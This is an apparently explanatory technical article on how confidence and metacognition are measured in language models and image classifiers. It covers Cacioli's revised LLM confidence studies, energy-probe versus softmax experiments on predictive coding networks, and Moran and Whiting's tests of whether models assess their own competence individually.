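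The position of the bins also affects the result. In one of Dayan's simulations, evenly spaced bins gave 0.12 bits and uneven ones 0.10, while in another the uneven bins gave slightly more. Two ratios are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same binning rule. AUROC2 avoids this problem because it can use the continuous scores directly.

Small samples inflate the ratio. Even if confidence is random, some bins will have a higher proportion of right answers than others by luck, and the formula counts any such difference as information. The estimate is never negative, so these errors don't average out to zero. With eight bins, a standard approximation puts the spurious information at about 0.05 bits for 100 answers and about 0.001 bits for 5,000.

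The usual correction is a permutation test. The researcher shuffles the correctness marks among the confidence scores, recalculates the information, and repeats this many times. The average over the shuffles estimates the information expected by chance, and the researcher subtracts it from the original figure. Cacioli used 2,000 shuffles and eight bins with equal numbers of answers.

### Three versions of one study

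Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* ran into both problems: a measure that didn't fit the task and grading that didn't fit the answers. It appeared in three versions between March and July 2026. Each covered four open models, which answered 5,000 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, which here control how randomly a model picks its words, for a total of 224,000 answers.

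The first version of Cacioli's paper used the relabelling method and reported differences in M-ratio between the models. The second version explained why those differences could not measure efficiency and switched to the information ratio, which reversed the comparison between the models. These are the second version's results on TriviaQA at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC2 | Information ratio |
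|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 0.855 | 0.328 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% | 0.839 | 0.292 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 0.831 | 0.276 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 0.747 | 0.143 |

Less accurate models appeared to have more informative confidence, with a rank correlation of −1. Cacioli was cautious about this and suggested that a better model's remaining errors might be harder to spot. The correlation could also be due to chance, because four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings will be exact opposites one time in 24 and either identical or opposite one time in 12. Cacioli also reports that the order by information ratio was the same on Natural Questions, but the preprint's figures for that dataset put Llama-3-8B-Instruct (0.192) ahead of Llama-3-8B-Base (0.140).

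The third version corrected the marking program, which had rejected correct answers when they appeared inside longer sentences. The correction had a large effect for Mistral and a small effect for Llama-3-8B-Base and Gemma.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC2 before | AUROC2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 43% | 56% | 0.855 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 43% | 48% | 0.839 | 0.847 |
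| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60% | 63% | 0.747 | 0.760 |

With the corrected marks, Mistral was no longer the least accurate model or the one with the most informative confidence, and Cacioli withdrew the claim that the two go together. Llama-3-8B-Base's confidence was still more informative than Gemma's. Llama got 74.0% of the more confident half of its answers right and 21.6% of the other half, compared with 80.1% and 45.3% for Gemma. The information ratio calculated from just these two halves is 0.21 for Llama and 0.10 for Gemma, almost the same as with the uncorrected marks.

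Two other findings held in both the first and second versions, even though the measure changed. Confidence was more informative in some subjects than in others, and for three of the four models it stayed about equally informative as higher temperatures lowered accuracy. The second version's figures for both findings came from the faulty marks. That fault should affect comparisons within one model less than comparisons between a terse model and a wordy one, provided the program missed a similar share of right answers in each subject and at each temperature.

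It may seem odd that bad marking *raised* Mistral's AUROC2. Random marking errors would have lowered it. If a share e of the answers marked wrong are really right, and they are a random sample of the right ones, then

measured AUROC2 = (1 − e) × true AUROC2 + e/2

because a right answer beats another right answer only half the time. But these errors were not random. If Mistral's long answers also tended to have low scores, marking them wrong would make the scores look like good warnings. The measure would then have been partly detecting wordiness.

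If 18.4% of rejections are mistaken, as they still were after the correction, the formula gives a measured AUROC2 of 0.79 when the true value is 0.85. That drop is larger than many of the reported differences between models. Switching between AUROC2, the M-ratio and the information ratio doesn't help, because all three are calculated from the same marks of correct and incorrect. The definition of a metacognitive readout also depends on those marks.

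### Thirty-three models on multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions are easier to mark because the answer is a single letter. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 language models, including several generations of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge. The questions covered six groups of subjects, with 250 from each. For each question, the models had to choose one of four options and state their confidence from 0 to 100.

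This time the mistake was in the confidence scores. The program that read the replies filled in 50 whenever it found no score. It did this for 980 of the 1,500 replies from OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, and the first version of the atlas presented that model's AUROC2 of 0.530 as a distinctive failure. On the 518 usable replies, the AUROC2 is 0.800. Cacioli removed the filled-in values and withdrew the claim.

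With all subjects combined, AUROC2 ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, which is chance, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. The average over the 33 models also differed by subject.

| Subject group | Mean AUROC2 |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

After a correction for 15 comparisons, the applied group was significantly ahead of every group except factual recall, and no other difference was statistically significant. The models were on average least accurate on the applied group, at 83%, so easier questions don't explain its lead. In an explanation the atlas did not test, Cacioli suggests that in law or medicine a model either has the relevant fact or lacks it, while a piece of formal reasoning can look plausible at each step and still reach a wrong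 conclusion.

A model's score in one subject group is much less reliable than its overall score. The typical group score is based on 20 errors, and 28 of the 198 are based on fewer than ten. When Cacioli split the questions in half at random, a model's pattern across the six groups in one half barely predicted its pattern in the other (a typical correlation of 0.16). Overall AUROC2 was much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.87. A few differences between groups are too large to be sampling noise, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science. But the table is not a reliable guide to which model is best for chemistry questions, for example. Subjects within a group were no more alike than subjects from different groups, so the groups may not mean very much.

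The atlas is more informative about why AUROC2 rises from one generation of models to the next, because every model was given the same questions. AUROC2 rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, mostly because the newer model made fewer confident mistakes. It correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older model had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. Its confidence on those it still got wrong was only 2.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. From Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5, AUROC2 rose from 0.708 to 0.798. The newer model fixed only 35% of such errors, but its confidence on the rest fell by 7.9 points, so the confidence itself had become a better guide to whether an answer was correct.

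All of these results come from one prompt and one set of questions. Twenty of the models had also been tested on other questions, where they had to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. Their AUROC2 values on the two tests had a rank correlation of zero.

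## A worked case: energy readouts against softmax

Cacioli's two studies of small image classifiers compare softmax with the K-way energy probe. The probe takes both its answer and its confidence score from the energy of a *predictive coding network*, a neural network based on a theory of the brain. Cacioli initially hoped this energy would separate right answers from wrong ones better than softmax does.

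### How a predictive coding network works

According to predictive coding theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts itself when a prediction fails. Stenlund (2025), in *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning*, traces the idea to Helmholtz in 1867 and its modern form to a 1999 model of the visual cortex by Rao and Ballard.

In an ordinary network, each layer holds whatever numbers the previous layer's calculation gives it. In a predictive coding network, each layer has a *state*, a list of numbers that can differ from what a neighbouring layer predicts. The difference is the layer's prediction error, and the *energy* adds up the squared errors:

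E = ½ Σ ‖state of layer l − prediction for layer l‖²

Suppose each layer holds a single number. The photograph predicts a hidden state of 1, and the hidden state predicts an output of twice its own value. If the output is free to vary, it becomes 2 and both errors are zero. Now suppose the output is *clamped*, or held fixed, at 7. With the hidden state still at 1, the output error is 5 and the energy is 12.5. Moving the hidden state to 3 gives a hidden error of 2 and an output error of 1, which lowers the energy to its minimum of 2.5. This adjustment of the states is called inference, or settling.

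For each of many training photographs, a program clamps the photograph at one end of the network and its label at the other, lets the states in between settle, and then changes the weights slightly to reduce the energy further. Each weight change depends only on neighbouring layers. This makes the method more plausible as a model of the brain than backpropagation, the usual training method, which sends error signals back through the whole network.

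In Stenlund's networks, each layer predicts the one below it, from the label down towards the photograph. *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues, 2024) classifies images with predictions that run the other way, from the photograph up to the label. When such a network classifies a new photograph, its output isn't fixed to a label, so the energy is lowest when every layer matches its prediction. Settling then gives the same answer as an ordinary pass through the network.

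### Clamping each class in turn

The K-way energy probe clamps the output at test time as well. For a network with ten classes, it works as follows:

1. Pass the photograph through the network to set the starting states.
2. Clamp the output at one class, with a 1 for that class and a 0 for each of the others.
3. Adjust the lower states for a fixed number of steps, usually 13.
4. Record the energy, then start again with the next class.

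The class with the lowest energy is the answer, and the gap to the second-lowest energy is the confidence margin. If the energies are 20.5 for cat, 22 for dog and 22.5 for fox, the answer is "cat" with a margin of 1.5.

The probe is appealing because the energy includes errors from every layer, while softmax depends directly only on the final layer. A photograph might produce a large "cat" logit even though the inner layers fit badly with the hypothesis that it shows a cat, and the energy might reveal that mismatch.

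There was already some reason for doubt, because in the one-number example settling always divides the starting energy by five, whatever the photograph and the clamped output. *JPC* (Innocenti, Yun-Farmbrough and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formula for networks with upward predictions and no non-linear functions. The settled energy is the squared error at the output, rescaled by a matrix that depends only on the weights. Every layer contributes to this energy, but the energy contains no information about the photograph that the output lacks.

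The margin also discards any increase in energy that all ten classes share equally, because it subtracts one class's energy from another's. A strange photograph that fits none of the classes can cause such an increase.

Cacioli first predicted, in a preregistered plan, that the way the errors changed during settling would help to identify mistakes. In early experiments, however, the states hardly moved, so there was little to analyse. Cacioli then tried the K-way probe, which at first got 37% of its answers right with an AUROC2 of 0.65, both well above chance.

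### The argument that the probe reduces to softmax

The energy-probe preprint explains why the probe should nevertheless do no better than softmax. The argument rests on five assumptions.

| | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A1 | The energy consists of the layers' squared prediction errors plus a cross-entropy term at the output. |
| A2 | The output stays clamped at the candidate class while the lower states settle. |
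| A3 | Settling barely moves the lower states from their starting values, which depend only on the photograph. |
| A4 | The top-down weights turn each clamped class into one fixed prediction for the layer below. |
| A5 | After training, this prediction is much closer to the layer's actual state for the correct class than for any other class. |

From these assumptions, Cacioli derives an approximate formula for the energy of class k:

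E_k(x) ≈ −ln p_k(x) + R_k(x) + C(x)

Here p_k is the softmax probability of class k, R_k is a residual from the lower layers, and C is the same for every class. Subtracting the lowest energy from the second-lowest removes C:

margin ≈ (ln p₁ − ln p₂) + (R₂ − R₁)

The first bracket is the *log-softmax margin*, which equals the gap between the two logits and carries information about whether the answer is right. Nothing in training pushes the residual to carry this information, so Cacioli expects it to act like noise and make the probe somewhat worse than softmax.

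This doesn't prove that the probe can never beat softmax, because a residual can be informative without having been trained to be. Cacioli says so in the preprint but was less careful in *IMA*, the notes that accompany the code (Cacioli, 2026). An April 2026 version describes the reduction as proved and the whole class of such probes as "bounded above by softmax".

The formula also uses the log-softmax margin, while the experiments use the ordinary softmax margin as the baseline. Cacioli treats the first as a monotone function of the second, which would make both rank answers identically. With ten classes the rankings can differ, because the ordinary margin also depends on the eight logits outside the top two. A residual of zero would therefore not guarantee equal AUROC2 values.

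### How the link to softmax depends on A5

In upward-predicting networks such as those of Pinchetti and colleagues, the starting states match their predictions at every inner layer, so all the error is at the output. *Predictive Coding beyond Gaussian Distributions* (Pinchetti, Salvatori and colleagues, 2022) shows how to replace the squared error there with a comparison of probability distributions, which gives −ln p_k for a clamped class k. In the earlier softmax example, the starting energies would equal the cross-entropy penalties, 0.41 for cat, 1.41 for dog and 2.41 for fox. The probe would give the same answer as softmax, with a margin equal to the logit gap of 1.

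Cacioli cites the 2024 benchmark and *JPC* for the energy formula, but the errors in the probe's energy come from predictions that run downwards. The network has an ordinary upward path, which sets the starting states and supplies the softmax readout, and a separate set of downward weights. Clamping the output replaces the network's own logits with the ones and zeros of the candidate class. The cross-entropy term then compares that class with itself. With ten classes its value is

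−ln [e / (e + 9)] ≈ 1.46

for every class and every photograph. It cancels from the margin, so the softmax probability has to enter the argument some other way.

According to Cacioli, it enters through the error in the hidden layer just below the output. Let h be the state of this layer, a list of 256 numbers, and let t_k be the downward prediction for class k. The energy contains half the squared distance between h and t_k, averaged over the 256 units. Cacioli treats this term as the negative log-probability of h under a normal distribution centred on t_k. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule converts it into the negative log-probability of class k given the photograph, plus a constant. Cacioli then uses A5 to equate this probability with the one that softmax computes.

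A5 is too strong. If the correct class's prediction were much closer to h on every photograph, the probe would always be right, apart from any disturbance by the residual, but it was right on about 70% of the test photographs. A5 is also too weak, because the argument needs the distances to match the softmax probabilities, and A5 doesn't guarantee this even where it holds.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose h has only two numbers, (1, 1), and the predictions are (2, 1) for cat, (1, 3) for dog and (−1, 0) for fox. Half the squared distances are 0.5, 2 and 2.5, which give the margin of 1.5 in the earlier example if the rest of the energy is 20. In general, leaving out the division by the number of units,

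E_j − E_k = h·(t_k − t_j) − ½(‖t_k‖² − ‖t_j‖²)

while the corresponding gap between logits is

logit_k − logit_j = h·(u_k − u_j) + (b_k − b_j)

where u_k and b_k are the final layer's weights and constant for class k. Both gaps are weighted sums of the same hidden numbers. They rank answers alike if the two sets of weights and constants match up to a common scale, but A5 doesn't require this.

Training the downward weights minimizes the squared error in predicting h from the label, so t_k should end up near the average hidden state for class k. The probe would then pick the class whose average is nearest. *Bidirectional predictive coding* (Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz, 2025) similarly describes purely top-down networks as classifying pictures by their distance to each class's average image, and such networks classify poorly.

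The lower layers add almost nothing to this. For the residual, Cacioli assumes that the clamped class passes down through the whole chain of predictions. In the energy formula, however, each layer's prediction comes from the *state* of the layer above. By A3, those states barely differ between candidate classes, so the lower layers' errors are nearly the same for all ten classes. The gap between the probe and softmax would then come mostly from the mismatch between the t_k and the final layer's weights.

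A3 has a separate problem, which Cacioli does not discuss. The program probably stopped while the states were still moving at full speed. In the trained network, 13 settling steps moved the states by an average of 0.00016 to 0.0021 per number, depending on the layer, and reduced the energy from 25.09 to 25.07. Cacioli concludes that settling does nothing. But the reported movements are about 1.2 times the reported gradients, which is how far the step size and momentum used would move the states if the gradient stayed constant.

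On the formula as written, the probe works only because it stops before the network has settled. The formula neither clamps the photograph nor requires the lowest layer to predict it, so only the starting states connect the energy to the photograph. All three lower states are free, so if the network kept running, each could move until it matched the prediction from the layer above. Every squared error would then fall to zero for every class, leaving only the constant 1.46.

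Cacioli concedes that A5 does "substantial work" and that a reviewer could fairly suspect that it assumes the conclusion. The title of the later preprint, *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, gives the main role to A1 instead. These accounts are compatible if cross-entropy matters through its effect on training. Replacing the cross-entropy term with squared error would only exchange one constant for another in the clamped energy, but it would change how the network learns its hidden states and logits. Cacioli's explanation in the later preprint also concerns training, specifically how large the logits become under cross-entropy.

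### One network and 1,280 photographs

Cacioli first tested the argument on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had about 2.1 million weights, with two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, followed by two ordinary ones. Cacioli trained it with a single random seed, which sets its initial weights, and evaluated both readouts on the first 1,280 test photographs after every fifth *epoch*, or pass through the training data.

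| Epoch | Probe accuracy | Softmax accuracy | Probe AUROC2 | Softmax AUROC2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.4% | 69.8% | 0.647 | 0.802 | −0.155 |
| 10 | 60.8% | 73.9% | 0.749 | 0.815 | −0.066 |
| 15 | 65.5% | 77.0% | 0.754 | 0.832 | −0.078 |
| 20 | 67.3% | 77.7% | 0.777 | 0.851 | −0.074 |
| 25 | 69.9% | 78.2% | 0.766 | 0.871 | −0.105 |

Softmax was ahead at every stage, as the argument predicts. Hanley and McNeil's approximation gives a standard error of about 0.017 for the final gap, even if the two readouts' errors were independent, so the choice of photographs is unlikely to explain the gap. This standard error doesn't account for the choice of seed, which could also matter.

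To check whether predictive coding had affected the softmax scores in some unusual way, Cacioli trained a matching network with backpropagation for the same 25 epochs. Its softmax AUROC2 was 0.853, compared with 0.871 for the predictive coding network, though each network had scored higher at some point during training. The comparison gives no clear sign that the training method explains the probe's deficit.

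The result changed when Cacioli built the probe differently. Cacioli trained a network with backpropagation for five epochs, froze it, and then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct each layer from the one above. The probe's AUROC2 was 0.767 and softmax's was 0.777. Their accuracies were 71.09% and 71.17%, a difference of one photograph.

Cacioli takes this as support for A5, because the decoder's training directly rewards agreement between the upward and downward paths. The distance formula suggests a more specific reason. If the decoder learned to reconstruct the hidden layer from the network's actual logits, its weights would tend to line up with the final layer's, and the probe would come close to copying softmax. The remaining gap of 0.009 is too small to distinguish from zero with 1,280 photographs. The comparison also changes the training method, training time and decoder at once,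 so it can't isolate the decoder's contribution.

Cacioli also added random noise at each settling step, in case a wider search of possible states revealed more. The test used a network trained for ten epochs with noise of size 0.01, and 50 settling steps instead of 13. Softmax had an accuracy of 73.9% and an AUROC2 of 0.829.

| Noise at test time | Probe accuracy | Probe AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 0.753 |
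| 0.001 | 58.1% | 0.752 |
| 0.01 | 56.7% | 0.736 |
| 0.1 | 28.6% | 0.573 |
| 1 | 10.2% | 0.509 |

More noise made the probe worse, until both its answers and its confidence scores were close to chance. This would be expected if the information is in the starting states, since noise can only blur them. Finally, Cacioli based each weight update during training on ten noisy samples of the states instead of one. Without noise at test time, the probe's AUROC2 was 0.754, almost the same as before.

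According to the preprint's summary, the probe was below softmax in all six conditions, but two of them don't compare the readouts. One measured how far the states moved, and the other compared softmax scores under two training methods. The *IMA* notes more accurately list four comparisons and two supporting checks.

### Ten seeds, with and without cross-entropy

*Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* uses ten seeds, which addresses the most obvious weakness of this work. Cacioli preregistered the study, which compares three versions of a network, all about the same size, on CIFAR-10. The first is a standard network trained with cross-entropy, and the second replaces cross-entropy with squared error. The third uses the bidirectional design of Oliviers and colleagues, in which each layer receives predictions from both above and below, with squared errors throughout.

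| Network | Probe accuracy | Softmax accuracy | AUROC2 gap (probe − softmax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, cross-entropy | 69.2% | 78.5% | −0.082 |
| Standard, squared error | 71.1% | 79.0% | −0.037 |
| Bidirectional | 77.6% | 77.4% | +0.008 |

The original result held up. With cross-entropy, softmax did much better than the probe (p < 0.000001). Removing cross-entropy more than halved the gap, and on the bidirectional network the probe did slightly better than softmax with every seed (p = 0.000027).

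Cacioli expected bidirectional predictions to make the states move more, which would test A3. Before collecting the data, Cacioli required the states to move at least ten times as far as in the standard network. They moved only 1.6 times as far, so the study didn't test whether a longer and more active settling process would help. Cacioli acknowledges this and concludes that bidirectional settling did not cause the improvement.

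The energy formula points to a simpler reason. Oliviers and colleagues give upward and downward errors separate weights, and in Cacioli's network the downward errors had a weight of only 0.00001 and made up less than 1% of the energy. Almost everything else came from upward errors. Since the inner states start at their upward predictions and hardly move, the main error is between the network's output z and the clamped class. Up to a constant factor,

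E_k ≈ ½‖z‖² − z_k + ½

The first and last terms are the same for every class, so the class with the lowest energy has the largest output. The energy probe's margin is therefore the logit margin, the gap between the two largest outputs. The nearly equal accuracies fit this explanation.

The lead of 0.008 then mostly reflects the difference between two scores computed from the same ten numbers, the logit gap and the probability margin. That may be useful, but it gives no evidence that the energy contains information about mistakes that the output lacks.

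A better test would need a network whose states change a lot as it classifies an image. Oliviers and colleagues found one promising setting by hiding parts of images. Their bidirectional networks filled in the missing pixels as they settled and stayed accurate with up to 80% of the pixels missing, while networks with only upward predictions did much worse once more than half were missing. Cacioli suggests another candidate, a form of training called prospective configuration, in which the settled states differ substantially from the starting ones. Neither of Cacioli's studies tested the probe in these settings.

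The ten-seed study replicates the original finding, but it comes from the same researcher and uses the same dataset and a similar small network. The probe could behave differently in a deeper network. This used to be hard to test because predictive coding loses accuracy as networks get deeper. On CIFAR-10, Pinchetti and colleagues reached 89% with a five-layer network but at most 70% with an 18-layer one, compared with 93% for backpropagation. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) includes a method for networks of more than 100 layers, so a larger replication may now be practical.

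### Shrinking the logits

Cacioli found that training with cross-entropy produced logits about 15 times as large as training with squared error or the bidirectional design. This is unsurprising, because squared error pulls the outputs towards 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, while cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises further above the rest. To test whether logit size mattered, Cacioli used temperature scaling to shrink the standard network's logits to the size of the squared-error network's. This reduced the gap by about 66%, from 0.082 to roughly 0.028.

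Temperature scaling can change the ranking of answers by softmax confidence, but it doesn't affect the probe's energies, which use clamped outputs instead of the network's own logits. The gap must therefore have shrunk because softmax's AUROC2 fell by about 0.054.

Cacioli describes the effect as logit-scale inflation and suggests that temperature-scaled softmax may be a fairer baseline. But AUROC2 depends only on ranking, and probability margins from the original logits separated correct answers from mistakes better than margins from the rescaled logits. A user has no reason to give up that advantage, so a new readout should have to beat the best simple alternative rather than a weakened one.

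The experiment is still informative because it compares two scores for the same answers. At a high temperature, the probability margin ranks answers in almost the same order as the logit gap. Much of softmax's lead over the probe therefore seems to come from the probability margin's dependence on the other logits, which don't affect the log-softmax margin in Cacioli's formula.

Cacioli attributes the remaining 34% to hidden representations that rank answers better after training with cross-entropy. That is possible, but the remaining gap could have another cause because it is between readouts that give different answers.

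### Different answers and shared photographs

Two further objections to these comparisons do not come from Cacioli. The first is that Cacioli scored each readout on its own answers, so the probe and softmax were tested on different sets of mistakes. On the standard network, the probe was also 9.3 percentage points less accurate than softmax. For ideal observers in a two-choice task, the accuracies in the ten-seed table alone would produce AUROC2 gaps of about 0.08, 0.07 and almost zero. The measured gaps were 0.082 and 0.037 in softmax's favour and 0.008 in the probe's.

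A ten-class task has different limits, so these figures are only a rough guide. A difference in accuracy could still account for a large part of the probe's deficit, but it can't explain the whole pattern. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error more than halved the AUROC2 gap but reduced the accuracy gap only from 9.3 to 7.9 points. In the single-seed study, the accuracy gap shrank from 13 to 8 points between epochs 10 and 25, while the AUROC2 gap grew from 0.066 to 0.105.

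Computing AUROC2 for both margins on the same set of softmax answers would show which is better at finding softmax's mistakes. The energy margin for each answer would be the lowest energy among the other nine classes minus the energy of the softmax answer. It would be positive when the softmax answer had the lowest energy and negative when another class did. A further test could check whether the two margins together do better than the softmax margin alone, since a weaker score can still add information.

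The other objection is that all ten seeds share the same test photographs. The p-values show that the gaps are consistent across training runs, but not how much they would change with another set of photographs. This matters little for a gap of 0.082 but could matter more for the bidirectional network's gap of 0.008.

At this accuracy, an AUROC2 of 0.83 has a standard error of about 0.012 with 1,280 photographs, which would fall to about 0.004 with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. The standard error of the difference between the two readouts should be smaller, because both use the same photographs and, on the bidirectional network, probably rank them almost identically. A bootstrap that resamples the photographs, keeping both readouts' results for each one together, would show whether a lead of 0.008 is likely to hold on new images.

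## Own competence or shared difficulty

Some photographs are hard for almost any classifier, because a fox is half hidden behind a fence or the picture is badly blurred. Suppose one of a network's inner layers encodes how blurred each photograph is, and a readout gives blurrier photographs lower confidence scores. Networks make more mistakes on blurred photographs, so the AUROC2 would be above 0.5 and the readout would count as metacognitive. But the same scores would predict any other network's mistakes about as well.

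Such a score lacks *individuated metacognition*, which *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) defines as a model's capacity to assess its own capabilities on each item in a way that is specific to that model and goes beyond any shared signal. The model must also do this "without exercising those capabilities", meaning without attempting the task first. A softmax score cannot meet this condition because it comes from the same calculation as the answer, but it could still be specific to one network.

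### Testing a score on someone else's answers

To test for individuation, we can have two systems, A and B, answer the same items, then compute the area for A's score against A's own right and wrong answers and again against B's. If the two areas match, the score contains no information specific to A. The areas nearly matched for the six photographs used earlier to illustrate the definition, where the final-layer scores had an area of 0.875 on the final-layer readout's answers and 0.889 on the inner-layer readout's.

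Suppose A and B each answer 100 questions.

| Number of questions | A's answer | B's answer | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | right | right | 0.9 |
| 40 | wrong | wrong | 0.1 |
| 10 | right | wrong | 0.5 |
| 10 | wrong | right | 0.5 |

A's score has an area of 0.98 for both A's answers and B's, yet it cannot distinguish the questions that only A gets right from those that only B gets right. If the score is raised to 0.6 on the ten questions that only A gets right and lowered to 0.4 on the ten that only B gets right, it separates the two groups perfectly. But the area rises only to 1 for A's answers and falls only to 0.96 for B's.

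The differences are small because A and B agree on 80 questions, which supply 1,600 of the 2,500 pairs of right and wrong answers. These pairs are the same whichever system's answers we use, so they raise both areas and limit the difference between them. On the 20 contested questions, A is right exactly where B is wrong, so the two areas for those questions must add up to one. They are 0.5 and 0.5 for the first version of the score, and 1 and 0 for the second.

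The comparison is harder to interpret when A and B differ in accuracy, because AUROC2 depends on accuracy. Comparing A's and B's scores on the same answers avoids this, but B's scores may then do better only because B is more accurate on the subject. The safest approach is to test each system's scores on both systems' answers and check whether scores do better, on average, on their own system's answers than on the other's.

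There is good evidence that confidence scores reflect a lot of difficulty shared across models. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, gave eight language models 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics. One of their scores measured how often a model's answers disagreed when a problem was reworded seven times. The rank correlation between this score and the share of the other models that failed the original problem averaged 0.53 on one collection and 0.56 on the other.

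The correlations with difficulty were still 0.42 and 0.55 when Bao and colleagues looked only at problems the model had solved. For example, Qwen3-8B solved an equation in complex numbers that three quarters of the models got wrong. When the researchers reworded it, Qwen gave the right answer only twice in seven attempts. Its inconsistency was a good guide to how other models would do on the problem, even though its own original answer was right. A score based on the model's uncertainty about each word correlated much more weakly with difficulty, at 0.24 and 0.26.

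### Twenty models say what they can do

Moran and Whiting tested 20 language models from seven developers, including several versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. They asked each model whether it could answer a question correctly without extra material, such as a Wikipedia passage or a worked solution. The model gave a brief reason and then answered yes or no. In most cases they also asked a second version of the question, telling the model that it had succeeded with the extra material and asking whether it could have succeeded without it.

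They first checked whether the models' yeses and noes followed a common pattern. Ordinary correlation is unsuitable for this because it depends on how often each model says yes. Suppose two models rank questions by difficulty in the same order, but one says yes to the easiest 90% and the other only to the easiest 10%. The ordinary correlation between their judgements is 0.11. A *tetrachoric correlation* assumes that each model has a normally distributed inner signal and says yes when the signal passes a threshold. It is the correlation between the two signals that would produce the observed share of questions to which both models say yes. In this example, the tetrachoric correlation is 1.

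Moran and Whiting then used *factor analysis* to look for a few underlying scales that could account for the correlations between all the models. If the models' judgements were unrelated, each of 20 factors would explain about 5% of the variance. If every model used the same scale, one factor would explain all of it. They ran the same analysis on the models' right and wrong answers, and checked whether the questions that ranked high on the main confidence factor also ranked high on the main performance factor. These are the results for the first version of the question.

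| Benchmark | First confidence factor | Second confidence factor | Correlation with performance, all items | Correlation, contentious items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 55% | 29% | 0.591 | 0.230 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 48% | 17% | 0.376 | 0.189 |
| LegalBench (contracts) | 36% | 31% | 0.038 | −0.028 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 25% | 12% | 0.209 | 0.000 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 36% | 21% | 0.431 | 0.075 |
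| SciCode (scientific programming) | 37% | 18% | 0.277 | 0.149 |

Moran and Whiting conclude that on factual tasks the models share one scale of difficulty and differ mainly in how readily they answer yes. The evidence for a single scale is mixed. On LegalBench the second factor is nearly as large as the first, and both are larger than those from shuffled data. Moran and Whiting suggest that some of the second factor is an artefact of noisy correlations from models that almost always answer yes or almost always answer no. They treat the factors for the mathematics and programming tasks as exploratory because the data did not fit the assumption of normally distributed signals.

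The last column covers only questions on which between 10% and 90% of the models were right and between 10% and 90% said yes. The correlations fall sharply, which suggests that confidence follows performance mostly on questions that nearly every model gets right or nearly every model gets wrong. Part of the fall is expected, though, because removing the easiest and hardest questions leaves less variation to predict. The correlation on MATH with the second version of the question was an exception, falling only from 0.360 to 0.344.

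### Does the more confident model do better?

The most direct test compares models in pairs. For each question, subtract B's confidence from A's, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and do the same with right and wrong answers. If models can assess their own competence, A should tend to succeed where A says yes and B says no. Moran and Whiting measure this with *Kendall's τ-b*, which compares how two lists order the same items:

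τ-b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)]

Here C is the number of pairs of questions that are in the same order in both lists, and D is the number in opposite orders. T₁ and T₂ count pairs tied in only one of the lists. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation.

The average τ-b across pairs of models was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. These values are tiny, but more pairs had statistically significant correlations than expected by chance.

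To interpret the τ-b values, Moran and Whiting shuffled the data in two ways. First, they shuffled all four lists separately, which destroyed every relation between them and gave an average near zero. Second, they kept each model's confidence paired with its own results but shuffled the questions independently for the two models. This gave a much higher τ-b than the real data on every benchmark except MATH.

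That may look odd, but it follows from how differences behave. Write P for performance, C now for confidence, and cov for covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Then

cov(P_A − P_B, C_A − C_B) = cov(P_A, C_A) + cov(P_B, C_B) − cov(P_A, C_B) − cov(P_B, C_A)

The first two terms measure how well each model's confidence predicts its own results, and the last two measure how well it predicts the other model's results. Shuffling the questions separately for each model removes the last two terms. The real τ-b is lower than the shuffled one because those terms are large, which means A's confidence predicts B's results nearly as well as it predicts A's. τ-b isn't a covariance, so the formula is only a guide, but the logic is the same as in the test with two areas.

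Even the small positive values may not reflect individuation. Suppose B fails every question and its confidence is always zero. The differences then equal A's own confidence and results, so τ-b is positive even if A's confidence follows only shared difficulty. A smaller gap in ability has a smaller effect of the same kind. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the average τ-b fell to about zero on every benchmark except MATH.

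On MATH, the effect came from pairs in which one model had been trained in step-by-step reasoning and the other had not. The median τ-b for these pairs was 0.129. Pairs in which both models or neither had this training showed no significant effect. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often tried to solve it. A simple program detected this from features such as numbered steps and phrases like "which gives". The researchers had no labelled examples, so they checked the program by reading samples.

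Moran and Whiting count this as a confound because their definition forbids attempting the task. That is reasonable if the question is whether a model can judge its ability in advance, but the resulting confidence can still be specific to the model, since trying a problem is a good way to find out whether you can do it. Two reasoning models showed no effect when paired, which is puzzling because if each based its judgement on its own attempt, the difference between their judgements should help predict which one succeeds. Perhaps a model is as likely to output "yes" after reaching a wrong solution as after reaching the right one.

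### Consensus against self-assessment

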